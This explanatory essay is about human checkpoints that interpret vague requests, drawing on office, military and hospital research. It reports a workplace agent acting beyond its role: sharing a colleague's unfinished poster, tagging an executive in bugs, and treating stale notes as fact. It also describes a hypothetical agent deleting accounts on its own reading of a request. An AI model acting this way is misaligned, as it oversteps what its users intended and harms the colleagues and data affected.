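# Human interpretive checkpoints in workflows automated by AI agents

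## How organisations interpret vague requests before acting on them

Work in organisations usually starts with a request, and requests usually leave things out. A manager asks a colleague to tidy some records, a doctor writes a short drug order, or a commander states an aim. Other people then decide what the words mean in that case before anything changes. An interpretive checkpoint is a point between a request and its effect where a person can work out what the requester meant and can change, hold or refuse the action. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term, but sociologists have studied what people do at such points since the 1960s.

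AI agents have made it more important in practice to interpret vague requests before acting on them. An AI agent uses a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to read and write) to plan steps towards a goal and carry them out through software tools. An agent with write access to a company's database can delete records within minutes of a manager's request, without a colleague reading the request first.

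### One request in an office

Suppose a finance director writes to the customer operations team, "clean up the old customer accounts before the audit". Messages like this are common in offices.

Suppose a director asks an analyst to "clean up" the "old" accounts. "Old" could mean accounts with no purchase for two years, accounts that customers have formally closed, or accounts left over from a previous billing system. "Clean up" could mean deleting, archiving, merging duplicates or correcting addresses. These readings combine into twelve different jobs, of which perhaps two would satisfy the director. The request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several actions whose results the requester would not value equally. Before doing anything, the analyst therefore asks the director a clarifying question to settle which action was meant. The director replies that the accounts closed before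 2023 can go.

Over lunch the analyst mentions the job to a colleague who once worked with the legal department. The colleague remembers that about sixty of those accounts belong to a customer who is suing the company. The lawyers have put them under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve records that may matter in a lawsuit, which the director didn't know. When the trimmed list reaches the database administrator, the administrator declines to run it as written, because deletion would also wipe the transaction history that auditors sample. The administrator offers to archive the accounts instead and books the job for Saturday, after the weekly backup. On Thursday the director talks to the auditors and writes again to ask that the 2022 accounts stay where they are. The head of customer operations then signs a change form, so that people know whom to ask if they later wonder why the accounts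 moved.

A process diagram of this episode would probably have three boxes in it: request, approval, execution.

### Five functions of a checkpoint

Together, these people did five different things, which are easy to confuse because one person in a small office often does several at once.

Clarifying draws on what the requester knows but did not write down. Adding local knowledge brings in what the requester does not know; the analyst could have questioned the director all afternoon without hearing about the lawsuit. Refusing can mean a flat no, but more often it means saying "not like that" and offering another way to do the job. Delaying can work without anybody thinking. The administrator chose Saturday because of the backup, and the director reconsidered in time only because three days went by. Fixing responsibility ties a named person to the action, which gives that person a reason to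 look before signing and gives everyone else someone to go back to.

A permission step is different and may perform none of the five functions. Suppose a manager receives forty access requests every Friday, each a line of codes, and approves them all before going home. The manager has consented, in that the requests could not have gone ahead otherwise. But the manager learned nothing about what the requesters wanted, knew nothing that they did not, had no practical way to refuse, and delayed the requests only for as long as it took to click. Even the manager's responsibility is doubtful, since the manager could fairly say that nobody can answer for a line of codes. A conversation can also perform some of these functions without being a permission step. The colleague at lunch had no authority over the accounts, and no approval chain would include that conversation, yet it prevented the loss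 of evidence in a live lawsuit.

The two differ in whether the person can see enough to judge what the requester meant and can then act on that judgment without too much difficulty.

### The same request in an agent's loop

Agents work in a cycle. The model reads the goal, its standing instructions and as much other material as fits in its context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. It breaks the goal into steps, then calls a tool by writing a command in a fixed format, such as a database query. Ordinary software runs the command and returns a result. The model checks the result and continues, changes the plan or stops. Commercial versions now work inside team chats and shared documents. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes them as following what a team is doing, breaking down broad objectives and running long workflows in the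 background.

If such an agent is given the director's sentence, it might list every account with no activity for 24 months, export a copy, delete the accounts and count what remains. Each step is reasonable. But the agent chose 24 months while planning, and the database receives only an exact filter condition, with no record of the other jobs the sentence could have meant. A final count of zero inactive accounts likewise shows only that the agent did what it planned, not whether the plan was what the director wanted.

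| Function | In the office | In the agent's loop, unless someone builds it in |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | The analyst asks what "old" means | Possible, since the agent can stop and ask; it can also pick a reading and go on |
| Adding local knowledge | A colleague remembers the lawsuit | Only if someone recorded the hold where the agent's tools reach, and the plan includes a search for it |
| Refusing | The administrator will not delete the history | The model may decline, or database permissions may block the command; no second person with a different job reads it |
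| Delaying | The job waits for Saturday | Gone; one step follows another in seconds or minutes |
| Fixing responsibility | The head of operations signs | A log holds the command, but nobody in particular answers for the 24 months |

Agents also have some advantages. An agent can search ten years of tickets for the words "legal hold" within minutes, even when the well-informed colleague is on holiday. Designers can also put a person back into the workflow. Many coding agents already pause for approval before running a risky command, though this may restore only a permission step.

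### Why written procedures leave the interpreting out

The question asked over lunch is an example of what Anselm Strauss, an American sociologist who spent years studying hospitals, called articulation work. This is the often unrecorded work of fitting tasks, people and circumstances together so that a plan can go ahead. Strauss developed the idea in "Work and the Division of Labor" (1985) and "The Articulation of Project Work" (1988). In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) explain that much of this work goes unnoticed because no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and the indicators depend on the setting. A question over lunch leaves no indicator, unlike a set of archived accounts. Anyone who designs an agent from tickets, logs and process diagrams will therefore copy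 only the work that leaves indicators.

Records can also mislead when staff fill them in afterwards. In the summer of 1979 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman recorded staff in the accounting office of a large corporation. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes the official procedure for paying a supplier as seven steps, chiefly matching the order, the delivery record and the invoice before issuing a cheque. When one overdue invoice arrived, the original order was missing and four delivered items appeared on no bill. A clerk and a supervisor noticed that they had only page two of an earlier invoice, and that the tax on it did not fit the one item listed there, so the four items had to be on the lost first page. The supervisor told the clerk to ring the supplier and offer payment of the new bill in exchange for a copy of the missing page. Once staff had worked out a bill's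 history in this way, they paid it and then filled any gaps in the file. An auditor opening such a file would find the seven steps completed in sequence. Suchman argues that staff produced this sequence case by case, and that the written procedure described the intended result but gave little guidance on how to reach it. She offered this single episode only as suggestive, but it shows how staff can interpret a case well and, by completing the file, remove the evidence that it needed interpreting.

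In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of people struggling with a photocopier's computerised help system, Suchman (1985) argues that it is reasonable for plans to be vague, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which others will carry them out. People use a plan as a resource while they deliberate rather than as a script. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which leaves out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in front of them. The map works only when the traveller matches it to the terrain. The director's short sentence similarly relies on a reader who will look at the accounts.

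Suchman retells an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood by it. Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy and distinctness until the students gave up and called the task impossible. Every explanation they added contained new things to explain. Office requests can work without the complete specification that the exercise rules out. A cut-off date and a list of exclusions would have taken half a minute to add and removed most of the twelve readings. Suchman's machine, from the 1980s, fitted users' actions to a stored plan, and a present-day language model handles loose phrasing far better. But the argument about terrain still holds, because however well a model interprets a request, it can match it only against circumstances its tools give it information about.

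People who can see the situation first-hand can also misread a request. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in the next room, who answered at random. According to Suchman's account, the students found sensible advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. A clerk who receives a garbled instruction may likewise find a meaning in it that nobody intended, and so never think to ask.

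Rules raise the same difficulty as plans, since a rule does not contain instructions for deciding when it applies. Don Zimmerman's 1970 essay "The Practicalities of Rule Use" describes receptionists at an American public welfare agency who had to assign applicants to caseworkers in strict rotation. When one interview ran long, they skipped that caseworker so that the next applicant would not have to wait, and they regarded this as following the rule properly. They were using discretion, a worker's freedom to decide how, or whether, a rule or order applies to the case at hand. Front-line welfare staff have a good deal of it, so it mattered that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts without a caseworker. Zimmerman's earlier study, *Record keeping and the Intake process in a Public Welfare Agency* (1969), examines how the files from such offices acquire the authority of objective, impersonal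 accounts of people's lives. The same question applies to software that takes those files as its input.

Trade unions have long used the work-to-rule, a protest in which employees do exactly what the rulebook prescribes and nothing else, and the service slows down or stops. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), gives the example of Paris taxi drivers who jam the centre of the city by observing every article of the traffic code. If the written rules fully described the work, following them to the letter would change nothing. The tactic makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because people working to rule want the service to stop, so when a rule has two literal readings, they choose the more obstructive one. An AI agent has no grievance, and its literal readings may be milder. But a work-to-rule does show that the rules alone permit a result that nobody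 who wrote them would accept.

In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) describe "uncertainty absorption", in which people draw conclusions from a body of evidence and pass on the conclusions without the evidence. For example, the analyst looks through thousands of accounts and sends the head of operations a single line, "4,112 accounts to archive", which leaves out the doubts about what counts as "old". Organisations could hardly function otherwise, because nobody at the top can reread everything, but whoever signs is relying on judgements they cannot see. A handoff between people can therefore remove doubt as well as raise it. In an office, a crude but fairly effective remedy is to ask the analyst, who is nearby and remembers which accounts were borderline.

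*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes much the same process in software. It defines an uncertain decision handoff as one in which a component commits to an intermediate decision while still uncertain, then transfers the result to another component that reasons or acts on it. A database query can hide doubt about what information the user needed, and a selected plan can hide doubt about whether the path is reliable. The component that receives the query treats it as settled and takes over responsibility for the next step. The 24-month filter is a decision of this kind. In an office, someone can ask a colleague which accounts were borderline, but in an agent system there may be no way to find out unless the designers kept a record of the alternatives.

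Delay has the least theory behind it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) summarises the work of the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith, whose idea of slack comes closest. Routine tasks can pass through narrow, fixed channels, but uncertain tasks that depend on one another need direct contact between units, better information systems, or slack resources. The days before Saturday and the colleague's unhurried lunch were both slack, and an efficiency review that counted only completed tasks would eliminate them.

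### Agents in workplace teams

There was little evidence on what happens when an agent joins this sort of setting until 2026, when several studies of real workplaces appeared. The study by Qadri and colleagues at Google covers the largest deployment, an agent that a large technology company had placed in more than 20 teams. The agent produced more than 11,000 responses over five months. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings, write documents and message people without waiting for a request. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026.

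Most of the reported trouble came from missing local knowledge. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as current and authoritative, so it quoted stale notes as settled fact and flagged differences between successive drafts as contradictions. One morning a group of developers found a mass of these comments and lost working time to them. In another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs because it mistook the vice-president's place in the organisation for a role in the work. It also posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster because the file was in the team folder and someone had asked how the poster was going. The agent had permission to open the file, but a human teammate would have guessed from the conversation that the poster was not ready to show.

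It also became unclear who was responsible. One participant had noticed that when the agent reacted to a call for help in the group chat, colleagues assumed the matter was dealt with and stayed silent, while the agent did nothing useful. Another compared the agent to an intern taking orders from nine people. When the agent made a mess, such as a series of cascading edits in a shared document, people could not easily isolate or undo the changes, because the software's makers had assumed that every editor would be a person who could explain an edit and reverse it.

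The same initiative was also useful. The agent brought up a design document that its author had posted a month earlier and that had got lost in the chat, and a technical lead then approved it. It also found a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. The interviews don't establish how often the agent's initiative helped or caused errors, because the researchers picked participants for their range of opinions and the developers had deliberately made this agent very forward. Most of the errors also wasted a morning of someone's time rather than destroying a database. The interviews do show that an agent can have permission to act without knowing when to act, in teams that had agreed to take part and knew the agent was there.

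Rosenthal and Iqbal's *Beyond the Org Chart* (2026), based on interviews with 24 people who work on products at a large technology firm, points to a slower effect. It found that collaboration between peers had become smoother with AI, but that informal practices such as mentoring and feedback from professional networks were at risk. Analysts may well rely on these practices to get to know someone who remembers the lawsuit. If so, a firm could keep every formal checkpoint, but the people responsible for them could know less after some years.

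When a machine takes over a task, some of the interpreting moves to the person who gives the instructions. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at work*, distinguishes two kinds of this work. Mundane articulation is the rote work of supplying basic context, often over several attempts, so that the system returns something usable. Productive articulation helps people reflect on their aims and refine them. The analyst's question about "old" involved a little of both, since the director had to look up a date and think about what the audit was for. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, argue that a person who receives a finished AI synthesis can judge whether it looks plausible but may not see what the system left out or how it weighed conflicting evidence. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the concern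 applies to any workflow that removes the early questions and relies on somebody to catch mistakes at the end.

### Friction as waste or as interpretation

Managers deciding what to automate hear two opposed accounts of handoffs and approvals. One is that most of them are waste. McKinsey's *How agentic AI challenges four rules your organization runs on* argues that firms came into being to lower the cost of doing business through markets, but that in many large firms the internal bureaucracy now causes more friction than the market would. It describes decisions waiting for steering committees and approval chains, and says that agents remove handoffs and delays and expose duplicate controls. There is a lot to be said for this account. Some approvals involve no interpretation, as when a form waits two weeks for a signature from someone who does not read it. Even Suchman's accounting office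 fits. The clerk and the supervisor showed skill, but they used it to make up for a lost sheet of paper, and a system that kept orders, deliveries and invoices together would have spared them the search.

The other account holds that handoffs involve interpretation nobody wrote down. In the Unhyped AI essay *You Are Not Deploying Agents. You Are Redesigning Work*, the adviser Stuart Winter-Tear uses the term "AI Translation Debt" for the unpriced work of repairing meaning as a job passes from one team or system to the next. People absorbed that work for years. Winter-Tear argues that when agents speed up each stage, savings in one department become costs in another, because the work returns as checking, exceptions pile up at the next handoff, and senior staff end up verifying output that moves too fast for anyone to follow.

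Both pieces are opinion from people who advise companies, and neither measures what a handoff costs or what problems it catches. Their positions are closer than their tone suggests. McKinsey warns of new risks to reliability and oversight and tells firms to ask where human judgement is irreplaceable, and Unhyped AI wants firms to cut every handoff they can. They disagree about the steps that remain once the obvious duplicates have gone. McKinsey complains of decisions that wait "even when the right action is clear", but the dispute is over whether it is clear at those steps, as the finance director believed it was until lunch.

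One possible solution is to record the interpretation in a form that software can use. In the 1980s Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores proposed office systems built on explicit categories of speech act, such as requests and promises. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, objected that such a foundation brings an agenda of discipline and control over the people who use the system. Winograd (1994) conceded that no scheme captures the richness of social life, but replied that categories can still be a good basis for building things people use. Both have a point in the customer accounts case. A form that requires a cut-off date and a choice between "archive" and "delete" would reliably clarify most of what the analyst did. But it would not have revealed the lawsuit, because the person filling it in did not know about it.

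*Artificial Organisations* argues that a limited context window constrains an agent much as limited attention constrains a person, so the structure around the agents matters more for reliability than the training of any one of them. Context windows may grow, and if people divide work because no individual can attend to everything, an agent with broader attention might need fewer divisions. But a single agent handling the whole chain would still lack facts that exist only in somebody's memory.

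What would tell waste and interpretation apart is a matter of counting, and few organisations have counted. Let p be the share of requests that would go wrong without a given step, q the share of those that the step catches, L the average loss when one gets through, and c the average cost of the step per request, waiting and needless questions included. The step earns its keep when

p × q × L > c.

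If a checking step takes ten minutes per request, one request in a hundred would go wrong, and the step catches half of those, it prevents one mistake for every 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, of work. That time is wasted if the mistake is a batch of wrongly archived accounts that someone can restore in an afternoon, but well spent if it is the destruction of evidence in a lawsuit. The value of the step therefore depends largely on whether the action is reversible, meaning that people can undo its effects with little effort or expense within a known time.

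The loss, L, is hard to estimate. An approval step delays every request but may prevent a serious loss only once in several years, so a three-month trial without it will nearly always look like a success. Accounts of disasters that an alert clerk averted overstate the step's value, because nobody records the thousands of requests that the clerk held up for nothing. A fair test would remove the step from a random share of requests, follow both groups long enough for errors to surface, and count the hours that other departments spend on repairs. Even that test would be too small to measure rare and severe losses, so deliberately planted errors would have to stand in for real ones.

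Tracing each correction to its source would also help. If most of the facts that changed a request were already in a searchable record, an agent that searches well can supply them and the organisation can remove the handoff. If they came from someone's memory or a phone call to a supplier, the organisation would lose those facts by removing the handoff.

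## Military orders: how well officers read a commander's intent

Military orders go out before the fighting starts. The analyst with the customer accounts could ask the finance director what "old" meant, but an officer who has to respond to something unforeseen in battle may be miles from the commander and often can't ask what the order meant. Senior officers therefore attach a short statement to the order, called the commander's intent, explaining what the operation is for and how things should stand when it is over. The US Army added the idea to its operations manual in 1982, borrowing from a German tradition of giving officers an aim and letting them choose the method.

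Crissman's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me* reproduces a statement of intent written for an operation in Anbar Province, Iraq, in early 2007, when Crissman commanded a task force of 850 soldiers. The purpose was to set up a permanent American and Iraqi presence in a city to protect and reassure the population and let basic services return. The three key tasks were to put American and Iraqi personnel together in three police stations in the worst districts, control access to the main roads and secure the hospital. The end state described residents who could see their own police and army guarding the streets, and who could get medical care. If one of the police station sites had been unusable, a company commander could have worked out from the purpose that another building in the same dangerous district would do, but not a safe one on the outskirts.

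Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, compare armies with air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where a distant supervisor also works through people on the spot. They cite a field study of technicians working with an expert system, in which the correct solution path differed from the prescribed one in 78 per cent of cases. Research on nuclear plants had found that some operators kept following a rule after circumstances had changed, while others abandoned it without knowing enough about the wider goal to improvise well. A statement of intent should help with both problems, because it gives people a reason to depart from the plan and some idea of what to do instead.

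### Shattuck and Woods's simulation

Shattuck and Woods studied four active-duty US Army battalions, each with four company commanders, to find out how well statements of intent work. Each battalion commander received an order from a brigade, the next level up, and worked with a staff to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders wrote their own orders from that and briefed them back to the battalion commander. All of them followed their standard planning procedures.

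An investigator then read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion, each describing an unexpected development. In one, the company could no longer complete its specific mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company had succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the statement of intent contained enough to guide the company commander in both cases.

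The battalion commanders said how they expected their subordinates to respond to the reports. The company commanders received the same reports and reasoned aloud on video. The battalion commanders then watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched their own. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers and commented on how each battalion had handled intent. Sixteen officers responded to two reports each, for a total of 32 episodes.

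The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53 per cent. Shattuck and Woods then removed six of these from the count. In three, the company commander had stayed in place, as the battalion commander wished, but only because the company commander had misread the report. In the other three, the two officers had chosen substantially different actions, but the battalion commander had accepted the response because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

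| Which responses count as matches | Matches out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All those the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without the three coincidences | 14 | 44% |
| The same, also without the three that differed substantially | 11 | 34% |

The abstract gives only the 34 per cent, which is probably why people quote that figure more often. Removing the coincidences makes sense if the aim is to measure understanding, since an officer who does the right thing by mistake will probably not do it next time. The other deduction is harder to defend because it overrules the battalion commanders about their own intent.

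Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, makes a related criticism in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). The battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a response matched the action they had in mind, but it would be more useful to judge whether it fell within their intent. A commander who wants a bridge kept out of enemy hands may picture a company dug in beside it, but would also accept one covering it from a hill. The three "right lines" responses may have met the commander's intent in a different way like this. Stewart adds that some of the 15 rejected responses may have as well, so even 53 per cent could be too low, though nobody went back to check.

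The sample is also small. If the 32 episodes were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 37 to 69 per cent for the looser count and about 20 to 52 per cent for the stricter one. But each officer supplied two episodes and only four battalion commanders did all the judging, so the episodes were not independent and the real uncertainty is wider. One commander who wrote unclear orders or marked harshly could have changed the result a good deal.

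The researchers also wrote the reports so that following the plan would no longer be enough. The figures therefore apply to the moments when interpretation matters most, not to ordinary days when officers could carry out the order as written. In the field, some of these officers could have asked for clarification by radio. Others would have been exhausted and under fire, and might have done worse than they did in front of a camera.

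### What separated matches from misses

The recordings give some idea of why officers succeeded or failed. Those who matched their commander first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred explicitly to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving.

The officers who missed the commander's intent generally did not mention it. One also misjudged times and distances and chose a response the unit could not have completed in time. A few would not act without more information. Some received news of enemy units but failed to account for it in their understanding of the battle. Others stuck to their assigned mission when a major event on an adjacent part of the battlefield was putting the larger goal at risk.

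Only some of these are failures to understand what the commander wanted, since an officer can grasp the purpose and still get the travel time wrong. The officers who held out for more information show that even sensible clarifying questions cause delay. Shattuck and Woods do not report how often each problem occurred. The recordings also don't prove that consulting the intent caused the matches, because the officers who consulted it may simply have been better officers. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and there was no clear sign in the data that the longer-serving ones understood their intent better.

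The people who wrote the orders were partly to blame. The army taught commanders to include purpose, method and end state in a statement of intent, and in these battalions the method was often very specific. Shattuck and Woods compare such a statement to a single marked path, which is useful until something unexpected blocks it. The subordinate then needs to know which other ways of reaching the goal are acceptable.

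### Stating the purpose and briefing back

A later experiment supports this diagnosis. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) compared how subordinates and their leader ranked possible courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task. When the mission changed unexpectedly, statements that gave the values for setting priorities produced more agreement than statements that prescribed particular actions. The finance director could have applied the same principle by adding "so that the auditors can follow every transaction they sample" to the message about the accounts. The analyst would then have known not to delete the transaction history, even if the director hadn't thought of it.

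Armies also ask subordinates to repeat the purpose of an order, because stating it does not show whether anyone has understood it. Crissman describes two steps. The first, the confirmation brief, comes within minutes of the order. Each subordinate explains why the operation is happening, what their own unit must do and what success would look like for it. In Anbar, six subordinate commanders did this in turn around a map, where they could all hear one another, and found places where they would need each other's help. The second, the backbrief, comes after subordinates have made their own plans. They tell the commander what they will do and why, when they will do it, where they depend on other units and what risks they see. A subordinate who has misunderstood the order may not know to ask a question, but describing the plan will usually reveal the misunderstanding.

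Crissman calls the operation an overwhelming success and partly credits these briefings, because many actions did not go as planned and officers on the ground had to decide for themselves. This is one commander's account of one operation, with no comparison, and Crissman now teaches the techniques to executives. The company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study had also briefed their orders back, yet they matched their commanders only about a third to a half of the time. This is probably because a briefing about the plan shows whether people understand it, but not what they would do if it failed. Shattuck and Woods therefore suggest checking subordinates' understanding against hypothetical situations.

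Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a similar method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Leaders spent 45 to 75 minutes taking their teams through invented scenarios, changing them with "what if" questions and discussing why an answer did or did not fit their intent. Agreement between leaders and subordinates rose significantly on a questionnaire, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. But the study had no control group. The researchers had also formed some of the teams that day from strangers, under a leader chosen at random, and an hour of almost any conversation might have increased agreement in those teams.

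Software can also give a backbrief. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues built a tool that interprets a commander's freely written intent and displays the result for checking (*How a machine can understand the command intent*, 2025). The platoon commanders who tried it were pleasantly surprised by how much it could interpret.

### Whether later studies found better results

None of these later studies repeated Shattuck and Woods's design, so they cannot show whether officers have improved on 34 or 53 per cent. Their results are mixed, and the most worrying ones are about people who misread the intent without noticing.

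Stewart's chapter in Stouffer and Farley reviews a large multinational exercise in which Andrew Leggatt asked more than 100 headquarters staff to mark statements about the commander's intent as true or false. The commander had helped to word the statements. Staff from countries where English was not the main language scored lower but were just as confident in their answers. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements, while all the teams were about equally good at recognising true ones. *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (Farrell, 2004) used several measures to study the same exercise and found that the staff's shared understanding of the intent was between medium and low. The staff had little training in a new planning method, reorganised themselves in the first two days and never produced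 the final order.

Better communication tools did not help in an exercise that American and Singaporean forces held in October 2006. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander’s Intent*, compared a headquarters that had text chat, email and face-to-face meetings with one that also had video conferencing, shared maps and documents that several people could edit at once. They scored the true-or-false answers with a measure called d′:

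d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true statements that a person accepts, F is the share of false statements that they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores zero. The group with the basic tools averaged 1.35 and the better-equipped group averaged 0.49. For a person who favours neither answer, these scores correspond to judging about 75 and 60 per cent of the statements correctly.

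The tools may not explain the gap in scores between the two groups. The groups had different commanders, and 67 per cent of the first group had served in peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with 18 per cent of those who answered in the second. The first group's commander also assigned one officer to make sure, largely in person, that everyone understood the intent. Despite their different scores, the two groups were about equally confident.

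Agreement among colleagues is also a weak safeguard against misreading. Stewart describes an Australian exercise in which three subordinate commanders largely agreed about how to respond to an event, but all three differed from their superior. People who are sure of a wrong reading and find that their colleagues share it have little reason to ask a clarifying question.

### Human interpretation as a benchmark

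These officers were trained, had a written statement of purpose, and worked in organisations that take the problem seriously. An analyst with a one-line message has much less to go on. People deciding whether software can take over a handoff therefore shouldn't assume that the person now doing the job reads requests correctly nearly every time. The military figures can't be used to estimate how often office workers do so, because the tasks are too different and the surprises were deliberate.

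Shattuck and Woods counted a response as correct if it matched what the commander expected, and nobody asked which response would have worked better on the battlefield. This standard measures how well officers work out what the commander wants, but it does not account for what the officer on the spot may know and the commander does not. In the customer accounts case, an analyst who deleted exactly the accounts the director had in mind would have scored a perfect match and destroyed evidence in a lawsuit. Researchers use the same standard when they test whether AI agents resolve ambiguity.

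Both problems are manageable on a small scale. A firm could write a few surprise scenarios, give them separately to the people who make requests and the people who handle them, and compare the answers. A third person who knows how each scenario should end could then mark both sets of answers.

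## Hospital drug orders: pharmacists and nurses who query prescriptions

In most hospitals, a doctor's drug order passes through a pharmacist and a nurse before the patient receives the drug. Either of them may hold the order and query it, and the pharmacist can phone the doctor to ask what it meant. The pharmacist checks the order against the patient's records and test results, while the nurse gives the drug and can see the patient. Researchers have counted the errors at this checkpoint for decades and have recorded what happened when hospitals changed it.

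### One order, from doctor to patient

Suppose a 71-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis breaks her hip. The doctor who admits her copies her regular medicines onto the drug chart, including "methotrexate injection, usual dose". Methotrexate suppresses the immune system. Arthritis patients take a small dose once a week, and taking that dose every day by mistake can kill them.

On Friday morning, the ward pharmacist reads the chart and finds an order for a methotrexate injection with no dose or day of the week. The route is also unusual, since many arthritis patients take tablets, and "injection" could mean under the skin, into a muscle or into a vein. Cancer specialists sometimes inject the drug into the fluid around the spine. The family doctor's record lists tablets, 15 mg a week, but the patient says her clinic moved her to an injection pen in the spring and that she uses it on Mondays.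 The clinic confirms 20 mg under the skin. The admitting doctor has gone home, so the pharmacist asks the doctor on duty to rewrite the order with the dose, the route and "Mondays only".

By Monday the order is complete and correct. The nurse who comes to give the injection has noticed that the patient is drowsy, is drinking very little and has passed hardly any urine since Sunday. The kidneys clear methotrexate from the blood, so if they are working poorly, the drug could build up to a poisonous level. The nurse holds the dose and calls the doctor, who orders a blood test, sees that the kidneys are failing and suspends the drug.

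If the pharmacist had filled the gap from the family doctor's record, the chart would have looked tidy, but the patient would have had the wrong dose by the wrong route. Reading the order more carefully on Friday could not have prevented the Monday problem, because the order suited the patient on Friday. Her condition changed over the weekend, and someone who could see her checked again before acting. But many real wards have no pharmacist at night, so a nurse may give the first doses before any pharmacist has read the order.

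### How many orders contain errors, and who catches them

The best-known British count of prescribing errors is the EQUIP study, which covered 19 hospital trusts in north-west England. On seven chosen days, pharmacists checked 124,260 drug orders and found 11,077 errors, about one for every eleven orders. According to the General Medical Council's *Causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees*, fewer than 2 per cent of the faulty orders were potentially lethal, and nurses, senior doctors and pharmacists corrected almost all the errors before they reached a patient. Two per cent of 11,077 is about 220, or fewer than two potentially lethal orders per trust per day.

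Digital Health's *One in 10 prescriptions have errors* reports that more than half of the errors arose because staff left out a medicine when admitting the patient, rewriting the chart or discharging the patient. Another 40 per cent came from illegible or ambiguous wording. A pharmacist can see ambiguous wording on the chart and query it, but to find an omitted medicine they have to learn from the patient or the family doctor what the patient was taking before.

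EQUIP counted only the errors that pharmacists noticed, and they normally get those corrected. An error that they all missed would appear in neither the total number of errors nor the number caught, so the finding that staff caught almost everything is less reassuring than it sounds.

*Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (David Bates and colleagues, 1995) followed 4,031 adult admissions to two American teaching hospitals over six months. Nurse investigators looked for errors separately by reading every chart daily and asking staff about incidents. Among the errors that harmed patients or could have, staff intercepted 48 per cent of those made at the ordering stage and none of those made while giving the drug. An ordering mistake still has to pass a pharmacist and a nurse, but usually nobody checks after the nurse who gives the drug. Chart reading misses errors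 that leave no trace, so the 48 per cent figure probably overstates the share that staff caught.

Experienced doctors' orders also need checking. AHRQ PSNet (2015), a US government patient-safety site, summarises a later analysis of the same 124,260 orders. Doctors in their first two years were more than twice as likely to make errors as those who had finished training, but the two groups made serious or potentially fatal errors at similar rates. An international review cited by the Royal College of Physicians found errors in 7 per cent of orders and 50 per cent of admissions. The figure for admissions is higher because each hospital patient accumulates many orders.

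Some British pharmacists can now prescribe independently. The NHS's *An investigation into prescribing errors made by independent pharmacist prescribers* covers 5,840 items from one hospital trust, where pharmacists made errors in 0.7 per cent of the items they prescribed and doctors in 9.8 per cent. The pharmacists' rate is based on only seven errors in 1,026 items, fellow pharmacists judged the errors, and the pharmacist prescribers may have had simpler cases. But the gap is large, and if it is real, some hospitals could prevent errors by having pharmacists write more of the orders, as long as someone else still reads them.

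### What electronic ordering changed

With electronic ordering, the doctor enters the order on a screen and the software sends it to the pharmacy. Nobody has to read handwriting or copy the order onto another form, and the software can block an order that has no dose.

Electronic ordering has had mostly good results. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) pooled 16 studies that compared electronic with paper ordering for hospital patients, excluding children. The rate of medication errors with electronic ordering was 46 per cent of the rate with paper (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 60). The rate of injuries from such errors, which only six of the studies measured, was 47 per cent of the rate with paper (31 to 71). Improved legibility can't explain all of the reduction, because the researchers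 left out illegible and incomplete orders wherever a study listed them separately.

Thirteen of the 16 studies compared a hospital before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time could account for part of the fall. The studies also defined errors very differently, and the share of hospital stays with an error before the change ranged from 3.6 to 99.9 per cent. Software that warned of allergies or drug interactions gave no significant further benefit, possibly because doctors who see many warnings start dismissing them.

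In seven of the studies, the researchers took their counts from pharmacists' routine checks of orders, so pharmacists in those hospitals were still checking orders after the computers arrived. The evidence therefore favours computers over paper when pharmacists also check the orders. It doesn't show what would happen if a hospital kept the computer and dropped the pharmacists' checks.

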